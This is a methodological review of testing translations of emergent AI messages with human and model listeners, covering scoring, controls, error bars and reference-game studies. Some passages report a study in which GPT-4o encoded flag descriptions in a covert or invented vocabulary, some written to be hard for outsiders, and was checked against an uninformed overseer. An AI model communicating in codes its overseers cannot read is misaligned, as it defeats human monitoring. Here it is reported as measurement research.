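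Good distractors are hard to make. Denamganaï had a language model alter one claim in each account while keeping the grammar, length and style. In a second check, a model acting as judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the one-claim edits. Some edits had merely replaced "benefits" with "advantages", and a listener who could not choose between those two accounts would not be wrong. In any kind of test, a distractor can also happen to be a correct answer. Eltahir and colleagues checked for this by asking three models whether any other option also answered the question, and flagged the question if two of the models named one.

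### True but empty

If a judge only marked translations as true or false, a translator could get a perfect score by writing "The model is processing text" every time, because that sentence is true of every activation in a language model. More generally, whenever a detailed account is true, so is every vaguer account that follows from it, so scoring truth alone gives no reason to prefer the detailed one.

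In a game with pictures, an empty translation already does badly because it fits all the candidates and leaves the listener guessing. Other tests need an explicit penalty. Denamganaï defines the *informativeness* of an account *c* as

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of all activations that the account is true of. With natural logarithms and invented frequencies, an account that is true of everything scores 0. "The text is about law", true of one activation in 20, scores 3.0. "The text is in French", true of one in 10, scores 2.3. If the two are independent, "the text is about law and in French" is true of one in 200 and scores 5.3, the sum of the separate scores.

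Nobody can check every activation, so Denamganaï also gives a version for a finite sample, 1/(1 + n), where *n* is the number of sampled activations that the account fits. In a sample of 99, the empty account scores 0.01 and an account that fits one activation scores 0.5. An account that fits none scores 1, the highest possible score.

It therefore only makes sense to score informativeness after checking that the account is true. Otherwise, a translator could earn credit for inventing details such as "the user is called James", which is very specific but usually false. Denamganaï says a translator should aim for the most informative of the true accounts. For a long translation, a tester could check each claim separately and score only the true ones for informativeness, so that a false detail would earn no credit and wouldn't reduce the credit for the rest.

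### What to compare the score with

Even a corrected score needs to be compared with scores from other conditions, because a listener may find the target without using the translation or miss it for reasons unrelated to the translator. Each condition below removes or replaces one part of the exchange and keeps the candidates the same.

| Condition | What the listener receives | What it helps to rule out |
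|---|---|---|
| No message | The candidates alone | The target stands out without a description |
| Random translation | A phrase drawn from the translator's whole list | Any phrase of this kind would do |
| Shuffled translations | A translation written for another item | Listeners rely on something that all the translations share |
| Untranslated message | The message as the machine sent it | Listeners could read the message without help |
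| Human speaker | A person's description of the target | The game is too hard, or the listeners are careless |
| The agents' own score | The original message, read by the receiving machine | The message never identified the target |

Listeners can score well without any message. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages from a reading test based on school exams, the models kept on average 57% of their multiple-choice accuracy. The equivalent check in a test of activations gives the listener everything except the translation. Denamganaï notes that a reader of the original conversation could in principle identify the true accounts without any explanation of the activation, and lists this as a control still to be run.

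Random and shuffled translations seem similar but control for different things. Andreas and colleagues drew their random translations from the messages seen in training, with rare and common phrases equally likely. Shuffling keeps the translator's actual output but reassigns it among the items. If a translator writes "bird" for 80% of the items, the listener will still read "bird" in about 80% of the shuffled rounds. Any advantage of the real translations over the shuffled ones must come from matching the right words to the right item.

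Listeners' score on the untranslated message matters most when the message is altered natural language. In a study by Carmeli and colleagues, GPT-4o described flags using a covert scheme. An overseer, also GPT-4o, that had not been told the scheme still picked the right flag in 53% of rounds, compared with 10% expected from guessing. A translation for that listener would have to beat 53% to be useful. A GPT-4o receiver that was given the scheme reached 98%, so the descriptions contained nearly everything needed to identify the flag.

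A human speaker is a less reliable upper limit. People may mention things that the machine left out, and then a faithful translation will score lower than the human description. A translation can also score higher. In a game with colours, Andreas and colleagues found that a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated machine messages than with human descriptions, probably because the machine's messages divided up the colours in a better way.

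### The share of the gap closed

A tester can combine three of these scores into one number:

share closed = (translation − random) / (ceiling − random)

The ceiling is usually the agents' own score. In Andreas and colleagues' driving game, a simulated listener read a translated message and guessed which of two states the speaker had been in. Random translations scored 0.50, translations by belief 0.57, and the agents with their own messages 0.85. Translations by belief therefore closed 0.07/0.35 = 0.20 of the gap between random translations and the agents' own messages. The ordinary correction for guessing gives 0.14 because it uses a perfect score as the ceiling, which the agents themselves did not reach. Translations by frequency scored 0.45, which is worse than random, so their share of the gap was −0.14.

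The share of the gap closed depends on the ceiling, so it is hard to interpret unless the ceiling is named. The same simulated listener scored 0.77 with messages from human players. With that score as the ceiling, translation by belief closed 0.07/0.27, or 26%, of the gap. The agents' score is the better ceiling for judging how much of the message the translation preserved, and the human score is better for judging how much this listener can learn from English messages.

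The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap between the ceiling and the score for random translations is small. For example, if the ceiling were 0.55 and random translations scored 0.50, an error of 0.03 in the translation's score would move the ratio by 60 percentage points. In that case, it is better to report the three scores without the ratio.

### How sure the score is

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15 listeners each play 20 rounds with two candidates, and that their accuracy is 0.60 over the 300 trials. The *standard error* estimates how much this figure would typically vary if the tester repeated the experiment with a new sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for independent right-or-wrong answers:

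standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 300) = 0.028

But 20 answers from one person are not independent. An attentive listener tends to get many rounds right, and one who has misunderstood the instructions tends to get many wrong. The *within-listener correlation* ρ measures how much more alike two answers from the same person are than answers from different people. If each listener contributes *m* trials, the variance grows by a factor known as the *design effect*, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

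design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

With ρ = 0.1 this is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. The 300 trials are equivalent to 300/2.9, or about 103, independent trials. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.9, from 0.028 to 0.048, and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, widens from 0.54–0.66 to 0.51–0.69.

A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme, since the same source puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. At 0.20, the 300 trials would be worth only 63 independent ones. Longer sessions do little to help, because with 15 listeners and a correlation of 0.1, their trials can never be worth more than 15/0.1 = 150 independent trials, however many rounds they play. Dividing the same 300 trials among 30 listeners, with ten rounds each, would make them worth 158.

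The tester has to record which listener gave each answer, because answers from the same listener may be correlated. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use*, a survey of medical and dental students in Pakistan, did not record which of ten institutions each student attended, so it could only recalculate its results under assumed correlations between students at the same institution. With about 36 students per institution, even a correlation of 0.02 would make the standard errors 31% larger.

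With such records, a tester can estimate the clustered standard error from the answers without assuming a value for ρ. Miller did this for a reading test with many questions per passage and got a standard error three times the naive one. He recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. The eight comparisons used to calculate a lineup's AUC are not independent either, because they all involve the same target. Denamganaï therefore calculates intervals by resampling whole conversations.

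The usual intervals can be too narrow when a test is small, even after the adjustment for clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating tests whose true accuracy they knew and checking how often the intervals contained it. A common remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger value from the *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of people. For the 15 listeners that value is 2.14, and the interval becomes 0.497 to 0.703, which just includes chance.

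The usual formula also fails when accuracy is near 0 or 1. It gives a standard error of zero for a listener who gets 20 out of 20 right, as if her accuracy were certain. For the same score, the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent answers, runs from 0.84 to 1. For clustered answers, they favour Bayesian models that include the clusters.

Comparing two conditions on the same items can recover some precision, since items that are hard with one translation are often hard with another. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.048 and are unrelated, their difference has a standard error of 0.068. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is only 0.048, by Miller's formula for paired scores. But a listener shouldn't see the same item twice, because she may remember it. The tester can rotate the conditions so that each person sees each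 item once and each item appears in every condition.

### Sampling items and translators

So far the calculation has treated only the listeners as a sample. If all 15 people see the same 20 sets of pictures, a few easy sets could raise everyone's score, and adding listeners would not reveal the problem. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that conclusions based on averages over items or people may hold only for the items or people tested. The remedy is a statistical model with *crossed random effects*, which treats both the listeners and the items as samples from larger populations. Psycholinguists often run one analysis by person and another by item instead. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, running the two analyses is better than ignoring the items, but it doesn't keep the rate of false positives at the stated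 level.

Translators vary too. If one person wrote every gloss, the result measures her glosses and gives little evidence about whether the messages are translatable or whether her method would work for other translators. In a balanced test, each source of variation adds to the variance of the average score by its share of the variance divided by the number sampled. Suppose that listeners and items each account for 10% of the variance in the invented example and translators for 5%, and that three translators each wrote a gloss for every item. The translators then contribute about 1.7% (5% divided by 3), more than the 0.7% from the listeners (10% divided by 15).

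| Variation included | Standard error at 0.60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (300 independent trials) | 0.028 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Listeners | 0.048 | 0.51–0.69 |
| Listeners and items | 0.059 | 0.49–0.71 |
| Listeners, items and translators | 0.086 | 0.43–0.77 |

These intervals all use 1.96, so the last one, with only three translators, is certainly too narrow. Three translators are hardly enough to estimate how much translators differ.

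When the translator is a model, sampling translators means retraining it from a different random starting point or testing models from several developers. This is expensive, and researchers often skip it. Denamganaï tested one released pair of models with one random seed, so those intervals cover variation between conversations but not between trained translators.

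## Experiments with simulated human listeners

The first tests of translation by belief used a program in place of human listeners. Andreas and colleagues fitted this *model listener* to examples of how people describe things, then had it read the translations. They used a program so that other researchers could easily repeat the test and compare their own translators. The scores are evidence about human listeners only if the program chooses roughly as people would.

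### Two colours, two birds and a foggy road

In the colour game, the candidates are two colours, and the translator could use any single word that occurred at least five times in the XKCD dataset, a collection of colour names. The bird game works the same way with two photographs, and the translator could use the 50 most frequent two-word phrases from an existing set of bird descriptions. The human examples for both games came from these datasets rather than from recorded play.

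For the driving game, the researchers did record people. Pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, steered two cars across an eight-by-eight grid. The researchers told them that they were in thick fog and could not see the other car, but could talk to its driver. Each player had to send at least one message per game. The researchers collected 382 games on five road layouts, with more than 2,000 messages, and set aside 100 games for testing.

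The machine agents learned to play all three games by trial and error, exchanging messages that were lists of 64 numbers. The translator then ranked English phrases by how well they matched each message. In examples from Andreas and colleagues, the best matches for one message about a bird were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". The agents seem to have told birds apart mainly by size and colour.

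In the *belief test*, the model listener takes a translation and predicts which of two states the speaker was in. For colours and birds, this is the same as playing the game. The listener is a simple regression model that scores how well each phrase fits each state. It treats a phrase as a *bag of words*, ignoring word order. This loses nothing for single colour words, but "go then wait" and "wait then go" would get the same score.

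The researchers compared translation by belief with random translations and with translation by frequency. They also ran the test in reverse, translating human messages into vectors for a machine agent to interpret. The last column of the table gives the share of the gap that translation by belief closed, with the agents' own score as the ceiling.

| Game | Who reads the translation | Random | Frequency | Belief | Agents' own score | Share closed |
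|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Model listener | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 72% |
| Birds | Model listener | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 56% |
| Driving | Model listener | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Colours | Machine agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 46% |
| Birds | Machine agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 22% |
| Driving | Machine agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 31% |

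Translation by belief beat translation by frequency in every row, though by only 0.03 when a machine agent read human colour words. When the model listener read people's own phrases instead of translations, it scored 0.83 for colours and 0.77 for both birds and driving. The translations closed 109% of the gap to those scores for colours and 93% for birds, but only 26% for driving. So in the two simple games, colours and birds, translated machine messages were about as useful to this listener as human ones.

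The driving result is much weaker. The published table has no error bars, and a tester would need about 200 independent rounds to distinguish a score of 0.57 from guessing at the usual 95% level. Andreas and colleagues point out that driving states are hard to identify from messages alone, even for players who share a language.

### A driver who cannot hear

The driving game also had a *behaviour test*, which measured how well the players did. The researchers replayed one side of a recorded human game, with every movement and message unchanged, and put a machine agent in the other car. The agent received translations of the human's messages. The researchers called the replayed human "deaf" because nothing the agent sent could change what the human did.

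The average reward was 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with translation by frequency, 1.54 with translation by belief, and 1.93 for two agents using their own messages. Translation by frequency therefore closed 24% of the gap between random translations and two agents, and translation by belief closed 33%. Most games evidently don't depend on the messages, since the share completed was 0.64 with random translations and only 0.67 with either kind of real translation, compared with 0.71 for two agents and 0.77 for two people.

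The replayed driver ignores incoming messages, so this test covers only translation from English into the machine's language. It provides no evidence that a person could drive safely using translations of the machine's messages.

### How closely the program matched people

Andreas and colleagues report that the model listener matched people's judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% of the time for birds and for driving, which they considered accurate enough for it to stand in for people. But with two candidates, two listeners guessing at random will agree half the time. After the usual correction for guessing, the agreement is 0.66 for colours and 0.54 for birds and driving. The paper doesn't report how often two people agree with each other, which would help in judging these figures because a program can hardly be expected to do better than that.

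Even if the 77% applies to the same rounds as the driving score of 0.57, it leaves a lot of room. In 100 such rounds, the program is right in 57 and wrong in 43, and people choose differently from it in 23. With only two candidates, whenever the program and a person disagree, one of them is right. The people's score depends on where the 23 disagreements fall:

- If they all fall in rounds that the program got right, people are right in 57 − 23 = 34 rounds.
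- If they all fall in rounds that the program got wrong, people are right in 57 + 23 = 80 rounds.

Human accuracy could therefore range from 0.34, far worse than guessing, to 0.80, better than the program's accuracy with human messages. The same calculation gives 0.52 to 0.98 for the bird translations and 0.69 to 0.97 for the colour translations. In all three games, the range for translation by belief overlaps that for translation by frequency, so the agreement rates alone don't show which method would work better for people.

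The extremes are unlikely. If people disagree with the program equally often whether it is right or wrong, then

human accuracy = 0.5 + (2g − 1)(p − 0.5)

where *p* is the program's accuracy and *g* is the rate of agreement. For driving, this gives 0.54. Under this assumption, the better method for the program is also the better one for people, but the advantage shrinks. At 77% agreement, people would get only 54% of it.

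It is also unclear what the agreement figures measure. The paper does not say which messages they come from, but 83%, 77% and 77% are exactly the model listener's scores with human speakers' own messages, so they may well be the same measurement. The paper describes people naming colours, describing birds and driving cars, but no session in which people chose between two colours, birds or driving states. This is an inference, but if it is right, the program "matched" a person whenever it recovered the state that the person had described. Nobody had then checked the program against human listeners, and the range of 0.34 to 0.80 has no support either.

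Good performance on human messages doesn't guarantee good performance on translations, because a translator can use words in ways that people would not. For a message about a magenta colour, the second-best translation after "magenta" was "hot". The word presumably comes from names like "hot pink", which the researchers had split into single words. A program that learned from those names would connect "hot" with magenta, but a person who heard "hot" and had to choose between magenta and orange might well pick orange.

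### The same examples on both sides

The researchers fitted the translator's model of human speech to the same training data as the model listener, so the two can end up sharing a code based on accidental patterns in that data. Suppose that in the 282 training games, the few drivers who wrote "ok" happened to be near the top of the map. The translator could then render a machine message from the top of the map as "ok", and the model listener would guess correctly. A person who had never seen those games would have no idea where the car was.

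Translation by belief probably gains more from such accidents than translation by frequency, because it chooses phrases for the inferences they support. That could inflate its lead in the table. The translator's model is a small neural network that predicts phrases from states, while the listener is a bag-of-words regression, so they won't share every error. A simple precaution would be to fit the translator to half of the recorded games and the listener to the other half.

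### Vision–language models as listeners

A current *vision–language model*, which takes both images and text as input, can act as the listener without training on the translator's data, and it can also process whole sentences. To replace people, though, it should do well on the descriptions they find easy and worse on the ones they find hard.

Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, compared how four open models and people who had not played interpreted messages from ten recorded games. In each game, a group of two to six people described 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes, over six rounds. Players in such games tend to settle on short names of their own. The new participants, about 90 to 110 per condition, read the messages and chose among the 12 figures, so chance accuracy was 0.083. The models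 did the same task, and the researchers used the probability a model gave to the target as its accuracy.

Without earlier messages, the models scored only slightly above chance. When the researchers mixed messages from different games in random order, people did fairly well from the start, and the models were on average 0.19 less accurate. When a model had already seen descriptions and answers from the same game, its accuracy rose to about 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 when the context came from other games. Accuracy also stayed low when the researchers removed the earlier descriptions of the particular figure, so most of the gain must have come from learning what that group called that figure.

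The same model can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well people would understand a translation. It may fail where a person would succeed if it sees only the translation, but after a few solved examples it may learn the translator's private code faster than a person would. The comparison of learning speeds isn't quite fair, because the models saw the correct answer for every earlier round, while people learned only whether their own choice was right.

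Tan and colleagues also checked whether the same messages were difficult for models and people. With messages in their original order, the correlation between a model's accuracy and people's accuracy on individual messages ranged from 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human sample. In reverse order, the correlations were 0.23 to 0.40 for models and 0.48 between the human halves. The models had particular trouble with body parts such as "leg" and "arm", which a tangram does not literally contain. Llama 3.2 mostly did better without the pictures, which suggests that it had been matching new messages to old ones and making little use of the pictures.

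*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of dogs and baskets instead. Its 80 conversations between ten pairs of students were recorded in 2001 and had never been published, so the models could not have seen them in training. In each conversation, one student described ten pictures in order and the other picked them out of 13. Each pair did this four times with dogs and four times with baskets. Seven models then read the transcripts and tried to reproduce the order of the pictures.

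The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round and the pictures. The open models never exceeded 43%. The students got everything right, but they could ask each other questions. A fairer comparison is with people who only listen, as a reader of translations does. Wang and colleagues did not test such people, but they cite a 1989 experiment in which overhearers matched about 80% of the cards in the first round and 90% by the fourth. The models did not improve consistently over the rounds, even when the researchers told them the correct answers.

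Part of the difficulty came from the format. When GPT-4o received one description at a time instead of a whole conversation, its score for dogs rose by 16 percentage points, although the gain for baskets was small and could have been chance. Scores also depended on the order of the pictures. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini the same first-round conversations with 30 different arrangements of the pictures. For a typical conversation, the middle half of the scores spanned about 20 percentage points. A tester who runs a model listener on only one arrangement could easily mistake the effect of picture order for a difference between translators.

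More capable models have appeared since both of these experiments, and they would probably score higher. But higher scores would not show whether models can replace people, because a model might find the right picture from a translation that confuses most readers. This would make the translation seem better than it is, and it might happen more often with a stronger model.

### Comparisons with people in 2026

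*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that training with simulated listeners helps a model communicate with human ones. Wright and Suhr trained a vision–language model to describe a marked object in a photograph, using other models as listeners, and then tested the descriptions on people. People found the object 75.2% of the time with descriptions written before this training, and up to 86% of the time with descriptions written after training with ordinary model listeners.

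It also made the descriptions longer, from an average of 15.4 words to as many as 24.4. Wright and Suhr got a different result with a listener trained to predict where a person would look after each word. Rewarding the speaker for guiding this simulated gaze cut the descriptions to 4.0 words, and people still found the object 80.0% of the time. A translator trained with a model listener could face the same trade-off. But this speaker started out with ordinary English, and people might do worse with descriptions of a machine's message.

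Two studies outside reference games are less encouraging. Both tested AI agents that carry out requests for a user, with a language model playing the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too rarely ambiguous, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in an average, and the average error may then change when a tester makes the items harder. The sizes of these errors may not carry over to reference games, because a user in a long conversation has more ways to behave unrealistically than a listener who picks one of two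 pictures.

People can also report that a description is unclear. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, prompted three vision–language models to request clarification in a reference game whenever they were uncertain. The models often failed to detect their own uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable request. A tester who wants confidence scores should therefore compare both the model listener's choices and its confidence with people's. A listener that is the same model as the speaker may also have an advantage over people, as Carmeli and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o's descriptions of flags to both GPT-4o and people.

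### When a model listener is worth using

Simulating listeners does not always save much money, though cost is often the first argument for it. Andreas and colleagues paid each of the two drivers $0.25 per game, a total of $191 for 382 games. Having people read a few hundred translations would probably not have cost much more.

Scale and repetition are better reasons to use simulated listeners. Wright and Suhr used about 38,000 images to train their speaker, and collecting a human response at every training step would have been impractical. Unlike a person, a model listener can also read the same item under every condition without remembering it. Anyone can rerun the test if the researchers publish the program and the data, but they can't always publish everything. Andreas, Dragan and Klein released their code and the driving games, but not the bird annotations, because Andreas was still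 trying to work out where his copy had come from and whether it was public.

One compromise is to run the model listener on every translation and have people read a random sample of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model listener's accuracy is 0.70 on all 2,000 translations. On the 200 translations that people also read, its accuracy is 0.09 higher than theirs. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.70 gives an estimated human accuracy of 0.61 on the full set.

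The program's 2,000 answers improve the estimate only if it agrees with people often enough on individual items. At 77% agreement, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, even if all the answers are independent. The 200 human answers alone would give almost exactly the same precision, so the tester could leave the program out. At 95% agreement, the standard error would fall to about 0.02, which would take more than three times as many human answers without the program. The tester has to measure agreement on the translations themselves, with listeners who have not seen the data behind them.

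## Experiments with live human listeners

In a study published in January 2026, Carmeli and colleagues tested some of their flag descriptions on people. GPT-4o saw ten flags and described one of them. A participant then read the description and chose the best match from the same ten flags, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10. The researchers created synthetic flags by having a language model rewrite the code for real ones, so that nobody could succeed just by recognising a country's flag. The 15 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and good English.

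In the *natural* condition, GPT-4o described the flag in up to five ordinary words. In the *efficient* condition, it made up a compact vocabulary for the ten flags and sent a single word from it. Four models also acted as listeners. Neither the models nor the human listeners received the vocabulary.

| Listener | Natural (five words) | Efficient (one word) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the same model as the sender | 0.97 | 0.71 |
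| Qwen2-VL | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Average of the four models | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| People | 0.85 | 0.43 |

People did about as well as the average model, but Pixtral lowers that average. The other three models scored higher than people in both conditions, though Qwen2-VL and Maverick were only 0.04 or 0.05 ahead with single words. People had even more trouble with another set of descriptions, which GPT-4o had written to be hard for outsiders to follow.

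The human scores come from a small sample. Each person answered ten questions per condition, drawn at random from a pool of 50. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 in the natural condition and 0.18 in the efficient one. If all 15 people took part in both, the standard errors are 0.026 and 0.046, and the 95% intervals are 0.79 to 0.91 and 0.33 to 0.53, respectively. The averages for the four models fall inside these intervals, while GPT-4o's scores are well above them. The intervals don't account for variation due to the choice of the 50 descriptions.

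### Ordinary words that suit a model better

GPT-4o made better use of the natural descriptions than people did, even though the descriptions were in ordinary English. Typical examples for flags are "four colorful geometric quadrants" and "quadrants, circles, triangles, stripes". These phrases are easy to understand, but it is hard to tell which of ten colourful, geometric flags GPT-4o would describe that way. Another copy of GPT-4o may be better at judging this than a person is.

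Careless listeners could also explain this gap. Suppose people understood the descriptions as well as GPT-4o but chose at random in 14% of rounds. Their accuracy would be 0.86 × 0.97 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.85, which is what the researchers found. With single words, the same lapses would give 0.86 × 0.71 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.62, but people scored 0.43. So the single words were harder for people than for GPT-4o, unless people stopped trying when the words became strange.

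The advantage with single words also seems to be specific to GPT-4o reading its own messages. Qwen2-VL was nearly as good as GPT-4o with natural descriptions, but with single words it fell almost to the human level.

Many of the single words were blends of English words, whose familiar parts can mislead a listener. In one round with real flags, GPT-4o sent "Redcross" for the Swiss flag. Its vocabulary defined the word as a red background with a white cross, but a second GPT-4o, which did not have the vocabulary, looked for a red cross and chose the wrong flag. A human listener might well have made the same mistake.

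The efficient messages were shorter as well as newly invented, which weakens the comparison between the two conditions. In another experiment with flags, Carmeli and colleagues cut the limit from five words to one without asking for a new vocabulary, and GPT-4o's accuracy with its own descriptions fell from 0.94 to 0.78. People never saw one-word descriptions of this kind, so their drop from 0.85 to 0.43 could be due to brevity, invention or both.

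### What the listener reads

People in the flag test read the messages exactly as GPT-4o had sent them. This is the most common design, and Wright and Suhr also used it to test their model's descriptions of marked objects. The score can show whether people need a translation.

In a direct test of a translation, people read the translation instead. The flag test could have included this, because GPT-4o's vocabulary came with definitions. In one round, it sent "Rondak", which it had defined as "A red background with a black-outlined circle". One group of listeners could read "Rondak", another its definition, and a third the definition of a different word, with all three groups choosing from the same ten flags. Listeners would have plenty of room to improve on 0.43, since a GPT-4o listener that received the sender's vocabulary found the right flag in 92% of rounds.

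Direct tests of this kind are rare. Andreas and colleagues tested a real translation method, but they used a program as the listener. The nearest example with people is the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, in which the translation was a fixed list of words.

Experimenters can also have a person play many rounds with the same machine and tell them after each one whether they chose correctly. This *interactive* design is well established in research on human conversation, and researchers now use it to test models that adapt to people. The score measures how well the person and the machine learn to communicate, so it depends on what the person learns during the game as well as on the words.

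### The words attached to an agent's symbols

In the last part of the photograph study, people saw the English word attached to each of the sender's 100 symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues took three successful rounds for each symbol, or two if they couldn't find three, giving the 298 pairs of pictures. They collected ten answers per pair through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

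People's accuracy of 0.68, against 0.50 for guessing, is good given how poorly the sender's vocabulary fit the pictures. The pictures came from an earlier game in which people had described objects in photographs, and those descriptions included any of the sender's 100 words for only 25 of the 298 pairs (8%). In most rounds, the sender had no word for what a person would have mentioned and used a loosely related one, such as "dolphin" for the sea. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between words found a strong relation between the target and people's choices, so the result doesn't depend on a few perceptive participants or a few easy words.

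But nobody had to translate an existing code in this experiment. The sender learned the words while it played, and this shaped how it used its symbols. The result shows that designers can make a code partly readable by building English into it. It is much weaker evidence that a translator could have found suitable words for the codes in the earlier parts of the study, which the agents developed without any English.

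The instructions may also have made the task easier. The researchers asked people which picture was more related to the word, rather than which one a speaker would have meant by it. For "dolphin", the sea is the obvious answer to the first question, but someone trying to work out what a speaker meant might wonder why they would say "dolphin" to point out the sea.

### Students paired with trained agents

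Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, tested people as both speakers and listeners. Their agents learned from 5,000 human captions to describe photographs, then improved by playing with one another. Each agent trained with a growing collection of earlier partners, which made a private code less likely to develop. The researchers wanted to know whether people would understand the resulting English.

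Forty-five students took part, as speakers in some games and as listeners in others. Each game had ten pictures, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10. For each training method, the agent speaker played 1,000 games with human listeners, and the agent listener played 400 games with human speakers. Pairs of students played another 400 games for comparison. Agents trained by the new method came closer to the human pairs' accuracy than agents trained by any older method. The paper shows the human results only in a bar chart, without exact figures.

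The students did not know who their partner was and never played two games in a row with the same agent. Otherwise, as Gupta and colleagues explain, a student might have noticed that a certain agent always called cats "onions". The student's score would then have risen even though the agent's English had not improved.

The agents' scores with each other would have been a poor substitute for the human test. In a version with only 2,000 captions, the most accurate agents had learned only by playing, without seeing any captions. Their messages had almost no overlap with human descriptions of the same pictures.

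The figures for human speakers are harder to interpret because the researchers filtered the students' descriptions. They tried each one on five other students and kept it only if at least four of the five games ended the same way. A description that half of all listeners understand would pass this check about 38% of the time, while one that 95% understand would pass 98% of the time. The researchers also dropped descriptions that differed too much from an existing caption of the same picture. Both filters probably removed descriptions that people found hard, so unfiltered human descriptions might have scored lower. The second filter may have helped the agent listeners too, since they had learned English from captions of the same kind.

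A second game used sentences instead of pictures. The speaker translated an English sentence into German, and the listener had to pick the original from ten English sentences, so people were reading translations in the everyday sense. Agents trained by the new method again did best. Each bar in this chart represents only 100 messages, and the description of the participants doesn't include how well they read German.

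### Twenty rounds with one speaker

The agents in these experiments did not adapt to the person they were playing with. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adapt. People who talk about the same thing repeatedly tend to shorten their descriptions, so that "the patio on the eighth floor" becomes "the patio". Models without special training usually keep writing long descriptions. The researchers had a speaker model write four descriptions of each target and gave them to a listener model. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked over longer or failed ones.

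People then replaced the listener model. Each game had four pictures and 20 rounds, split into five blocks in which each picture was the target once. After each choice, the listener saw the right answer. The researchers recruited 65 people for games with photographs and 60 for games with tangrams. Each person played one game with the new speaker and one with a comparison speaker, in random order. The two games used different pictures.

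Over a game with photographs, the new speaker's messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In one tangram game, the speaker first mentioned a "triangle tail" and later left it out without causing any mistakes. A speaker trained only for success had higher accuracy overall, but its messages were much longer and people did not improve with it over the game.

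These results show that a model can develop useful abbreviations with a person, but the same design would be a poor test of a translation. Suppose a speaker used one fixed nonsense word for each picture. The listener has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing correctly in the first round, and then she sees the answer. A new word must belong to a picture that doesn't have one yet, so her chances in the next three rounds are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If she remembers all four words, she makes no mistakes in the other 16 rounds. Her expected accuracy over the game is (2.08 + 16)/20 = 0.90, even though the words would mean nothing to anyone else.

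Scoring only the first block would only partly solve this problem. A listener who tracks which pictures have already been targets can score 0.52 in that block without reading the messages, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four pictures. It is simpler to show new pictures in every round and withhold the answers until the end.

Vaduguru and colleagues also recorded how long people took to choose. The last time a picture came up, people responded faster to the new speaker than to the one trained only for success, with both photographs and tangrams. Some of this difference must come from the new speaker's messages being shorter. People who had played with photographs expressed no clear preference when asked which speaker was easier or quicker to understand, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the difference in speed.

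In another kind of interactive experiment, the machine and the person create the words together. Carmeli and colleagues describe work by Kouwenhoven and others in which people played with people, language models with language models, and people with language models. All three kinds of pairs developed shared vocabularies, and playing with people brought the models' conventions closer to human ones. A person who helped create such a vocabulary may not need a translation, but a newcomer would still have to learn it.

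### Instructions, attention and skill

A listener's score can depend on what she knows about the messages before she starts. Carmeli and colleagues have some evidence of this from GPT-4o listeners. Those that were not told the sender was using a special language scored lower than those that were, by 0.10 to 0.15 with flags and by 0.30 to 0.40 with computer-generated scenes of shapes. The informed listeners probably also had the sender's vocabulary, so the warning may account for only part of the difference. Still, a tester who compares raw messages with translations should give both groups of listeners the same explanation of where the words come from.

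None of these four studies describes an attention check for listeners. Vaduguru and colleagues instead admitted only people who had completed at least 1,000 tasks on the recruitment site with an approval rate of at least 99%, and paid them a bonus of four cents for every correct answer. They also excluded one pair of people because the speaker's messages were uninformative and the listener had scored at chance. That pair was only there for comparison. In a test of a translation, removing listeners who score at chance would be a serious mistake, because a bad translation would cause listeners to score at chance.

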